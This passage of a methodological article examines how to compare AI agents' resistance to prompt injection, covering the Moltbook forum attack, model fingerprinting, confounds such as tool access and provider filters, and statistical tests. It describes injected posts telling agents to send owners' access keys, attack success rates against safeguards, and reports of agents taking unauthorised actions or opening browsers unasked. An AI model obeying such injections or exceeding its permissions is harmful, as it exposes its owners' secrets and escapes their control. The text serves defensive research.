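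The campaign has two larger gaps as a comparison of agents. Nobody knows how many agents read the posts and ignored the link, so the 1,000 addresses could represent most of the readers or a small fraction. Zenity Labs also could not determine which models the forum's agents were running, so the published results would not show whether one model followed the link ten times as often as another.

### Accounts and the people behind them

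Like the token-minting operation described earlier, Moltbook's database suggests that the forum had far fewer operators than accounts. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security company gained access to the unprotected database at the end of January 2026. The database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. In *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026), Gal Nagli of Wiz said he could register a million agents in minutes.

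A few people with scripts could have created most of the accounts, so the average of 88 agents per owner does not mean that a typical owner ran that many working agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that all but eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles controlled a single agent, and they conclude that the forum had no multi-agent operators. But one person can easily create several X accounts, and in their data the median account had no followers and 98.8% still had the default picture. Zenity's researchers ran several agents on the forum under separate identities without difficulty. The number of active accounts per owner is probably somewhere between one and the ratio that Wiz found, but neither dataset can determine it.

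Wiz also found that a person could publish as an agent by sending a simple web request. Anyone who found the exposed database could take over an agent's account or edit any post, and Wiz confirmed this by changing a live post. Fortune (2026) reports Nagli's view that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. For an attack from those first days, a researcher therefore can't be sure that the archived text is what agents read, or that an agent wrote the reply. Wiz reports that the forum had fixed the database by 01:00 UTC on February 1.

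### Using a shutdown to find autonomous accounts

An owner who tells an agent what to reply changes the outcome, so researchers would like to separate such accounts from agents that run on their own. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to do this by measuring how regularly accounts posted. Li calculated the coefficient of variation for each account, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the mean gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li took scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

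Li then used a natural experiment to check the method. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, by Li's account, and cancelled every agent's access token. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and Li expected closely involved owners to do so first. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of accounts overall.

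The design is ingenious, but the shutdown itself may have caused the irregular posting that the score measures. Suppose an agent posts every four hours for 80 hours, goes silent for 44 hours because the site is down, and then posts again. Its score would be between 1.4 and 1.5, so Li's method would classify it as human-influenced even though it never missed a check. In an earlier version of the paper, Li describes calculating the score from all of an account's posts and mentions no correction for the shutdown. Every account that posted before the shutdown and returned early would have this long gap in its record.

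The comparison figure of 36.9% is also doubtful. It matches the share of irregular accounts in the earlier version, which used fewer posts, but the corresponding share in the revised version is 54.8%. The revised paper also contradicts itself about the result. According to one passage, agents on timers resume before human operators because they need no reconfiguration, but according to another, their owners have to reconnect them. Li's shutdown times are 68 hours apart rather than 44, and Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded a spike in activity on February 1 and 2, when the site was offline according to Li.

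Other evidence does not support the method either. In the earlier version, accounts with irregular timing were somewhat more likely to have promotional content and owners with no followers on X, but both associations disappeared in the larger dataset. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that 99 of the 100 busiest accounts still active in March had irregular timing, although they acted in bursts too rapid for any person to produce. One performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, while Li counted only posts, so the two measures differ, but the result still shows that an account can have irregular timing without a person operating it.

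Timing is more useful for finding accounts that share an operator. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments collected up to February 5. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, so one operator probably ran all four.

### Identifying the model

An agent's own statement about its model is the easiest evidence to collect, but few agents make one. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of 108,490 agent profiles, or roughly 1,600, named a model. Of those, 89% named Claude, and fewer than 200 named anything else. Agents that name a model may also differ from the rest, for example because their owners are more interested in the technology.

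The statements may also be wrong, because an owner can write anything in a profile or switch to a cheaper model later without updating it. Asking the agent directly is also unreliable, because its answer may come from its persona file, and models sometimes misidentify themselves. Some harnesses also use more than one model, so the model that writes the answer may not be the one that read the attack.

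Web servers can collect better evidence by observing how a visitor behaves. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a website with five small tasks, such as finding a button that appears only when the cursor is over a panel. They recorded how each visitor set up its connection, the contents and timing of its requests, and how it clicked, typed and scrolled. A simple classifier then distinguished six agent products from one another, from people and from traditional crawlers with 100% accuracy.

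Three of the six products (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) ran the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the classifier could still tell them apart. The method therefore recognises products by their harnesses, so it helps identify the product but not the model it runs. After three requests, the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of cases it finds with the share of its predictions that are right, was only a little above 60%. A visitor that opens one tracked link and leaves may not provide enough data.

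An agent's actions can reveal its model when the harness is known. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models carry out research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon, all in the same harness. They recorded only the actions on the page and the time between them, and trained a classifier to identify the model from these records. Its F1 scores for individual models ranged from 45% to 96%, where guessing would give about 7%. Random delays between actions made the classifier much worse, but retraining it on delayed sessions largely restored its performance.

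The classifier's performance fell almost to chance when Lugoloobi and colleagues trained it on sessions from one harness and tested it on another. Training on both harnesses raised the F1 score to between 0.74 and 0.81. The classifier was also unreliable at recognising that a session came from a model outside its training set. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored above 0.6 for most models, but the model that was easiest to identify when included in training scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks when left out.

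A researcher would therefore need example sessions from every likely combination of model and harness, which is difficult on a forum where owners can configure agents as they like. Many agents also fetch pages as text, without a browser, and leave no clicks or scrolling to analyse. Most importantly, a fingerprint on a linked page identifies only the agents that followed the link. It can show that 300 visitors probably ran one model and 100 another, but not how many agents running each model didn't follow the link.

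Cryptographic signatures would identify products more reliably. A web request normally includes a user-agent string, a short text naming the browser or program, but any program can send any string. IP addresses are also ambiguous, because many services rent machines from the same cloud companies. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes that agents sign their requests with a private key. Each request includes the web address where the agent's provider publishes the matching public key, and the receiving server uses that key to check the signature.

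A valid signature shows that someone with the provider's key signed the request, but not who is operating the agent or which model it runs. Signing is optional, and if only some products do it, a researcher who counts only signed visits will leave out the rest, including many personal agents on their owners' machines. Even if a product signs every request, the provider can change the model behind it without changing the signature.

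## Separating the model from its tools, permissions and users

A researcher who knows which model each exposed agent ran and what each agent did may still draw the wrong conclusion about the models, because the agents' setups also differ. Some owners let an agent run any command, while others give it access only to a calendar. Some owners review every action before the agent takes it, and developers put filters of differing strength around their models. Any of these differences between agents confounds the comparison if it affects how often they comply with attacks.

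### An example in which the safer model looks worse

Suppose agents A and B each read the same malicious post 1,000 times. The post contains an instruction to send the owner's access key to a web address. An agent with shell access can run commands on its owner's computer, so it can search the disk for the key. Without shell access, it can send the key only if the key appears in the conversation. A has shell access 900 of the times it reads the post, and B has it 100 times.

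| Exposures that ended with the key being sent | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| With shell access | 90 of 900 (10%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Without shell access | 1 of 100 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| All | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |

Overall, A looks three times worse than B, although it is safer both with and without shell access. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because shell access is dangerous for either agent and A has it far more often.

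Standardisation removes the imbalance by applying each agent's two rates to the same mix of exposures. For an even split, the calculation is:

- A: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%
- B: 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 2% = 7.0%

The researcher's choice of mix changes the size of the gap between A and B. If 90% of exposures had shell access, as in A's case, the rates would be 9.1% for A and 11.0% for B. If 10% did, as in B's case, they would be 1.9% and 3.0%. A has the lower rate in every mix because its rate is lower both with and without shell access. If A were safer with shell access and B without it, the ranking would depend on the mix, and it would be better to report the two groups separately.

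### When to adjust for tool access

For the model question, researchers should adjust for tool access. In the example, A is the more resistant model.

For the product question, adjusting can hide the biggest risk. If A's developer switches on shell access by default, that access is part of the product, and the relevant comparison is 9.1% against 3.0%. But if A's owners switched it on themselves, the 9.1% reflects their choices and may not apply to a new customer. A company that sets its own permissions should compare the agents under the mix of permissions it plans to use. If it bans shell access, the rates are 1% for A and 2% for B, so it should choose A. A company that expects to use the agents as their present owners do should choose B.

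In either case, researchers should adjust only for conditions that held before the agent read the post. A model that recognises the trick has no reason to run a command, so comparing only the exposures in which an agent ran one would exclude the refusals that the study needs to count.

An agent may also be able to do more than its list of granted tools suggests. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Code, running Claude Fable 5, to find the cause of an unwanted scrollbar. The agent opened two browsers on his computer to investigate, although he had not told it to use any browser automation. An agent with shell access therefore belongs in the same group as agents with a browser, even if its settings don't list one.

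### Tools, permissions and human approval

A model usually looks less resistant to attacks when it has more tools, because more of its attempts to follow an attacker's instructions succeed. Nolan reports Willison's warning about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent needs all three to leak a secret on a stranger's instructions. For attacks that steal data, grouping agents by whether they have this combination is therefore more useful than grouping them by how many tools they have. The terminal described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) has only limited network access, so a model using it could try to obey an instruction to send out a file and still fail.

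The kind of tool also affects how often attacks on a model succeed. According to VentureBeat's summary of figures Anthropic published in February 2026, none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the breach rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If A's owners mostly use it for coding and B's let it control a screen, A may look safer for that reason alone. Comparing the agents within one kind of task would reveal this.

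Permission settings determine what an agent may do without asking. Strict settings make a model look safer, because an observer who sees only the outcome can't tell a blocked attempt from a refusal. In the Nx attack, for instance, Gemini ran into a rule that confined it to its workspace. Researchers can distinguish blocked attempts from refusals if the logs record attempts separately from completed actions. Without logs, they can check whether the attack text also asks for something that needs no permission, such as adding a word to a reply. If an agent adds the word but doesn't follow an instruction to send a secret key, its permissions may have stopped it, but the model may also have judged the first request harmless and the second dangerous.

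Human approval has the same effect when the owner rejects a harmful action, but it gives little protection if the owner approves everything without reading it. Timing is a rough way to check whether anyone approved an action, since one that follows a post within seconds at four in the morning probably had no human approval. If A runs overnight on a timer while B mostly works with its owner watching, a fairer comparison would use only overnight exposures.

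### Provider-side filters

Many providers run classifiers on the text that enters or leaves their models, which makes the models look more resistant than they are. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio tested several versions of OpenAI's model for biological misuse. The versions had the same underlying model but different safeguards. On one set of harmful requests, an early version without the system-level classifiers rarely refused, while every version with the full production safeguards refused. Someone who tested only the public product could not have known how compliant the underlying model had been.

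Frequent empty responses can be a sign that a filter, rather than the model, stopped an attack. The security company Reco gave Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly identical safety scores, but 61% of Fable's responses were empty, compared with 1% of Opus's. Reco treats the empty responses as Fable's own defence, but an outside tester would see the same result if a filter had withheld the model's responses.

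Anthropic measured the effect of its safeguards in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, its September 2026 report on the model's testing. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each scenario, and the safeguards were probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test used attacks developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and its safeguards also included a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded without and with these safeguards, for models with thinking switched on.

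| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26 → 2.05 | 9.70 → 2.42 | 2.68 → 0.39 | 0.30 → 0.09 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87 → 12.80 | 86.87 → 34.09 | 90.93 → 18.21 | 19.47 → 15.76 |
| Computer use | 0.07 → 0.07 | 2.50 → 1.93 | 0.18 → 0.18 | 2.25 → 1.46 |
| Browser | 2.64 → 0 | 6.04 → 0.09 | 2.09 → 0 | 0.28 → 0 |

Against the stronger coding attacker, Sonnet 5 was by far the most robust model without safeguards, but Fable 5.1 ranked first with them, because the probes cut Fable's failures by more than three-quarters and Sonnet's by only about a fifth. A buyer and a model developer could therefore reasonably prefer different models based on the same test.

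Even the figures without safeguards do not measure the model alone. Anthropic left other classifiers running, and when one of them detected a possible cybersecurity or biology risk, it could pass the request to an older model. In the test with the older coding attacker, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses credited to Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic concludes that the fallback explains almost all of the gap between Fable 5.1 and the more robust models. This is plausible, but the classifiers did not divert requests at random, so the ones left for Fable 5.1 may have contained easier attacks.

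Headline results often describe the whole product rather than the model alone. The Decoder reported that no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios against browser agents running Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software. In the later test in the table, again no attempts against Opus 5 succeeded with safeguards, but 2.09% succeeded without them.

Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, has a benchmark of indirect injections from its public competitions. On this benchmark, Anthropic reports that an attacker given 15 attempts has a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 and a 9.2% chance against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of the other companies' models in its comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a nearly identical set of attacks. Astra had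 its safeguards switched on. The Claude models ran without their injection-specific safeguards but with the fallback, and Anthropic does not know which filters protected the other companies' models. Claude's missing safeguards would normally make attacks more likely to succeed, so they probably don't explain its lead, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the lead comes from the model.

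### System prompts and memory

The system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model, can bias the comparison in either direction. A warning about instructions in web pages should lower compliance, while an order to finish every task without asking questions may raise it. The Datadog workflow that resisted two injections had such a warning in its system prompt, which may partly explain Claude's refusals.

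OpenAI measured the effect of one such instruction, a confirmation policy that tells the model when to stop and ask the user. The test used simulated workplaces where ambiguous tasks gave models opportunities to do harm, such as making purchases without permission. The policy reduced the share of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Sol therefore looked 5.5 times as risky as Astra without the policy and 2.7 times as risky with it. The tasks did not test injection specifically, but the results show that a prompt can greatly change the apparent gap between two models. Researchers can check for this by comparing the harnesses' default prompts, where these are public, and repeating the test with the same prompt for both models.

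An agent's memory can also raise or lower its resistance. The agent will resist a suspicious post more easily if it has stored a warning about such posts, and less easily if an earlier attack persuaded it to trust the account posting it. Memory can also delay the harm. An agent may save the injected instruction and carry it out a week later, after a researcher has already counted the agent as resistant. Comparing agents on their first known exposure reduces the influence of earlier attacks, and following them for longer catches delayed actions.

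### Differences in owners, dates and targets

People who choose a model for its reputation for security may also set it up carefully, which makes the model look more secure than it is. They may also trust it so much that they give it more freedom, which can make it look less secure. The owner's influence is easiest to see when one owner runs two models or switches between them. If the difference between the models mostly disappears when the researcher compares agents with the same owner, it probably came from the owners.

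Silent version changes usually favour the agent exposed to the attack later, because its developer had more time to fix the weakness. Such changes can come within weeks of a release. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to a system card on September 22, 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes an update to both models on October 7. Two versions of each model could have read a malicious page that was online throughout that period. The provider can also change its filters without changing the model. Anthropic says it can adjust the range of borderline requests its classifiers block, and that it set a wider range for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

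A changed default setting can mislead even professional testers. Gray Swan found that runs it had labelled "without thinking" for several Claude models had used thinking because the default had changed. The error matters because, in the corrected computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time with thinking and 3.57% without it. Researchers can check for such changes by plotting compliance by date and looking for a sudden jump, or they can compare only agents that encountered the attack within the same few days.

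Models tested later can also be at a disadvantage, because attackers improve. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* notes that OpenAI's o3 joined the competition late, which may have inflated its failure rate. New attacks also affected Opus 5's score on the Gray Swan benchmark. The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, while Anthropic's later system card gives 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added new attacks. The use of fallback models may also have contributed to the difference.

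An attack aimed at one company's model makes that model look worse. This can happen even if the attack names no product, because an attacker may have tried many wordings on one model and published the one that worked. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* tested attacks designed for each model on all the others, and they generally worked best on the model they were designed for. Models from the same company also tended to share weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 13 models faced 272,000 attempts. It produced 95 attacks that worked against the open-weight model Qwen but not against any closed model. Someone who saw one of those 95 outside the competition might conclude that only Qwen was vulnerable, even though every model in the competition was vulnerable to some attacks.

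Training can create the opposite bias. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to find injections and trains its models to resist them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that one technique, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If a public attack uses a technique that one company has trained its models to resist, that company's agents have an advantage that may not extend to other techniques. The best check for both biases is to compare the agents on several attacks by unrelated authors, because a difference that appears with only one attack is weak evidence of a difference in general resistance.

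### When one agent affects another

The comparisons so far assume that one agent's response does not affect the next agent's. Statisticians call such an effect interference, and it is common on a forum. If an agent replies to a malicious post with a warning, later agents may read the warning along with the attack. If another agent reposts the attack, more agents will read it, and some may trust the new source more than the original. Nolan quotes Gal Nagli of Wiz as saying that agents "just pick up information and spread it like crazy".

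The direction of the bias depends on which agent reads first and what the early replies say. Suppose agent A checks the forum every half hour and agent B every four hours. A sees most attacks before anyone has commented, while B often sees them after others have replied with warnings, so B looks more resistant. If the early replies endorse the post instead, B looks less resistant. The same bias can arise on GitHub, where an AI reviewer may read what another reviewer has already written about a pull request.

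Models also differ in how much they engage with other agents. OpenAI gave two models a browsing task and a simulated message board that contained instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates would probably be lower in normal use. Still, a model that engages more with other agents' messages will probably encounter more attacks and more warnings about them.

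Researchers can use timestamps to restrict the comparison to agents that read the post before the first reply, or on GitHub to cases in which each reviewer went first. A difference that appears only among later readers probably comes from something the earlier agents wrote.

### Ways to isolate the model

The most direct remedy is stratification, comparing A and B only within groups that share the same tools, permissions and other settings. Two groups were enough in the constructed example, but ten yes-or-no differences would produce 1,024 possible groups, and a study of 2,000 exposures would average about two per group. A researcher therefore has to choose the few differences that matter most for the attack. For a post that tries to steal a key, these might be shell access, permission to contact unfamiliar addresses, and whether a person was watching.

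Researchers can also compare the same model in different harnesses. If its compliance rate differs sharply between them, the harnesses or their users must be responsible for at least part of the difference. Some companies also offer one model under two sets of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A difference in how they respond to an attack couldn't come from the model itself, but it might come from their users rather than the safeguards, because Anthropic vets the organisations that receive Mythos.

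To study the model's effect, it is more useful to compare different models in the same harness. OpenClaw allows this because its owners choose which model to connect. However, the same instructions do not always suit two models equally well. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has separate advice on approval rules and on instructions written for earlier models, because Fable 5.2 behaves differently from its predecessors. A harness tuned for one model may put another at a disadvantage. If both models appear in two harnesses, the researcher can check whether the difference between them is similar in each.

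Researchers can also check for unrecorded confounds with a negative control, an outcome that the suspected confound can affect but the model cannot. One example is the kind of script flaw that hackerbot-claw exploited. Suppose that projects using agent A fall for injected instructions more often than projects using agent B. If A's projects also have more of these script flaws, their maintainers are probably less careful about security, and the difference in injections may have little to do with the models. If the flaws are equally common in both groups, careless maintainers are a less likely explanation, although A's maintainers could still be careless about the permissions they give an agent.

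## Calculating the difference and its uncertainty

Once researchers have recorded which agents were exposed and matched the agents' setups as closely as they can, they can subtract agent B's compliance rate from agent A's. The hard parts are deciding which rates to subtract and estimating how far off the result could be.

### The quantity to estimate

Researchers should define the quantity they want to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand, before they count anything. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes comparisons of attack methods that measured a different quantity for each method, like a drug trial that compares three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. In one comparison, a new method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The new method scored a success if the most promising of 392 responses to a prompt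 was harmful, while its rival had only one response per prompt. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time, so these scores do not show that the new method was better.

For the product question, the estimand is the difference in compliance rate among exposed agents:

Δ = P(*Y* = 1 | *E* = 1, A) − P(*Y* = 1 | *E* = 1, B)

Here *E* = 1 means that the agent was exposed, and *Y* = 1 that it complied. For the model question, the estimand is the standardised difference, in which each setup *s* has a chosen weight *w*(*s*):

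Δ(model) = Σ *w*(*s*) × [P(*Y* = 1 | *E* = 1, A, *s*) − P(*Y* = 1 | *E* = 1, B, *s*)]

Both versions rest on four assumptions.

- **Known exposure.** The researcher can tell *E* = 1 from *E* = 0, even for agents that did nothing.
- **Same attacks.** Both agents met the same mix: P(attack | *E* = 1, A) = P(attack | *E* = 1, B).
- **Equal detection.** P(recorded as complying | *Y*) is the same for A and B.
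- **No interference.** One agent's response does not change another's *Y*.

Comparing models requires two more assumptions. Let *M* be the model an agent runs, and let *Y*(A) and *Y*(B) be the outcomes that would have occurred in the same place with model A and with model B. Within each setup *s*, *M* must be independent of *Y*(A) and *Y*(B), so that nothing hidden affects both the choice of model and the outcome. Both models must also occur in every setup, meaning 0 < P(*M* = A | *s*) < 1.

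Equal detection, meaning that the judge makes errors at the same rates for both agents, is easy to overlook. If the true rate is *r*, and a judge catches a share *t* of real compliance and wrongly flags a share *f* of everything else, the expected measured rate is *tr* + *f*(1 − *r*). Suppose both agents comply 5% of the time and the judge catches 90% of those cases, but it wrongly flags 4% of A's safe responses and 1% of B's. The expected measured rate is then 8.3% for A and about 5.5% for B. The judge could wrongly flag A more often if A tends to quote the malicious instruction when it warns its owner. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two automated judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Researchers can check for unequal error rates by grading a sample of each agent's responses by hand.

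### A paired comparison of 200 attacks

Suppose that agents A and B have each read the same 200 attacks once.

| | B complied | B did not comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complied | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| A did not comply | 4 | 178 | 182 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The compliance rates are 9% and 5%, so Δ is 4 percentage points. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, researchers can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the 16 attacks on which the agents differed (the discordant pairs). If the agents were equally resistant, each of these attacks would be as likely to have beaten A as B, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is

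*p* = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.077

The numbers in brackets are how many ways 16 tosses can give zero, one, two, three or four heads. Equally resistant agents would therefore produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider this exact version of the test too cautious. They prefer the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split (here 0.028) from the exact *p*-value, giving 0.049. In the 9,595 scenarios they examined, its false positive rate never exceeded 5%. That is a good reason to use it, but only if the researcher commits to it before seeing the data. Otherwise, they could pick whichever version gives the result they want. Even so, the result is fragile.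 If one of the 12 attacks had succeeded only against B instead of only against A, the mid-*p* value would be 0.14.

A confidence interval is more informative than a verdict. With the variance formula in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*, the standard error is

√{[(12 + 4)/200 − 0.04²] / 200} ≈ 0.020

and the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 0.1 to 7.9 points. If the agents had read two separate sets of 200 attacks, the same rates would give an interval from −1.0 to 9.0.

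Pairing narrows the interval when the agents tend to fail on the same items, as Miller (2024) explains for language model tests in general in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Agents often seem to fail on the same injections. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), injections that worked on GPT-5, the most robust model tested, worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average. *ASPI* (2026), a study of injections that arrive while an agent is asking for clarification, also uses paired differences and the exact McNemar test.

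The test allows for randomness in the agents' responses, but a list of the 12 attacks that succeeded only against A would be less reliable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled a small Llama model 20 times on each harmful prompt and found that a single response disagreed with the majority verdict about 7.5% of the time. At that rate, about 15 of A's 200 results would differ from the majority verdict over repeated runs.

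### Attacks that share a template

The calculation so far treats the 200 attacks as independent. Suppose instead that they come from 20 templates, with ten near-copies of each. An agent that resists one copy will probably resist the other nine, so the copies add less information than their number suggests. The usual correction is the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of attacks per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a template. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the 200 attacks are worth about 54 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.9, and the interval for Δ becomes −3.5 to 11.5 points. What had looked like a borderline result is now compatible with either agent being the more resistant.

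The correlation can be much higher than 0.3. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generated about 45 questions from each of its rules and found a correlation of about 0.9. The resulting design effect of about 40 reduced the effective number of questions to roughly 130 and widened a typical margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points. That correlation was calculated from each model's own scores, but a paired comparison needs the correlation between the differences (A's result minus B's), which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses. The correlation between differences will be lower if a template is equally hard for both agents, so researchers should estimate it from their own data.

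Collecting more copies of the same template soon adds little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that the effective number of repeated ratings per group can never exceed 1/*ρ*. Likewise, at *ρ* = 0.3, one template counts as at most 3.3 independent attacks, and 20 templates count as at most 67, however many copies of each are collected.

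The design effect is itself an approximation, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls the effective sample size a first-order heuristic. A more direct method is to treat each template as one observation. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* describes a version of McNemar's test, by Durkalski and colleagues, that does this. When all templates have the same number of attacks, the researcher takes *d*, the number that beat only A minus the number that beat only B, for each template and calculates

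χ² = (Σ*d*)² / Σ*d*²

If the 16 discordant attacks all come from different templates, χ² is 8²/16 = 4 and *p* is 0.046. The failures could instead be clustered, with seven of A's 12 from one template, three from another and one each from two more, and B's four all from a fifth. The table of 200 attacks and the total of 8 would be the same, but χ² would be 64/76 = 0.84 and *p* would be 0.36.

Researchers can also resample whole templates. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks built from 47 templates and measured how often they took actions the user had not authorised. To compare two models, the researchers drew 47 templates at random with replacement, recalculated the difference, and repeated this 10,000 times. DeepSeek V3.2 took unauthorised actions 16.4 percentage points more often than GPT-5.4, with an interval from 8.9 to 24.8, which excludes zero even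 after accounting for tasks that share a template. With only 20 templates, the intervals tend to be too narrow.

Attacks by one person also form a cluster, because they are no more independent than copies of a template. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successful attacks in their competition, all from one participant.

If 1,000 agents read the same forum post containing an injection, their responses can give a precise compliance rate for that post, provided the agents belong to many owners. But for estimating compliance with injections in general, they are a sample of only one template.

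### How many exposures to collect

An agent with no observed failures may still be vulnerable. If the true compliance rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent exposures is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For 60 exposures, this chance falls to 5% when *r* is 4.9%, so seeing no failures is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Dividing 3 by *n* approximates this upper limit, a shortcut known in medicine as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, along with asking how thoroughly anyone looked for the harm. If the 60 exposures were ten copies each of six templates, with the same correlation of 0.3, the upper limit would be about 17%.

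Having no failures is also weak evidence that an agent is more resistant than one with a few. If A failed three times in 60 exposures and B never failed in 60, chance would still be a good explanation. If the agents were equally resistant, each failure would be equally likely to come from either one, so all three would come from the same agent about a quarter of the time.

Researchers can estimate in advance how many exposures they will need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the 5% level, each of two unpaired groups needs about

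*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Distinguishing a 1% attack success rate from a 3% rate takes roughly 765 exposures per agent. Small studies can detect only large differences. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) used 50 prompts for each combination of model, attack and task, and reports that this sample can detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more when success rates are near 50%.

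Detecting a difference between rates of 9% and 5% would take about 635 exposures in each of two unpaired groups, or about 390 independent attacks in a paired study with the same pattern of disagreement between agents. The invented study of 200 attacks had about an even chance of reaching significance, before allowing for attacks that share a template. With ten copies per template and a correlation of 0.3, it would have needed about 145 templates. Khodayari and Acharya's 363 templates would be enough if both agents had been tested on them.

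### Unknown and repeated exposure

All these formulas require a known denominator, the number of agents exposed. Suppose 30 agents running model A visibly obeyed a post, and between 300 and 3,000 were exposed to it. The compliance rate is then between 1% and 10%. This range comes from uncertainty about exposure rather than from chance, and collecting ten times as many failures will not narrow it if the number exposed remains just as uncertain.

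Ranking two agents takes less information than estimating their rates, because

rate of A / rate of B = (failures of A / failures of B) × (number of B exposed / number of A exposed)

If 30 agents running model A obeyed the post and 15 running model B did, A has the higher observed rate as long as fewer than twice as many agents running A as running B read it. A researcher who can show that the two groups of readers were about the same size can therefore compare their rates without knowing that size. Even this would be difficult on Moltbook, because so few profiles name a model.

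The opposite problem arises when the same agent reads an attack many times. If an agent has a 20% chance of complying at each reading, its chance of complying at least once in ten independent readings is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An agent that checks a forum more often will look less resistant. Suppose two agents each comply with a pinned post 2% of the time they read it. The chance of complying at least once within a day is 62% for an agent that checks every half hour and 11% for one that checks every four hours.

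The figure of 89% also assumes that every agent has the same 20% chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general formula in which each query has its own probability:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

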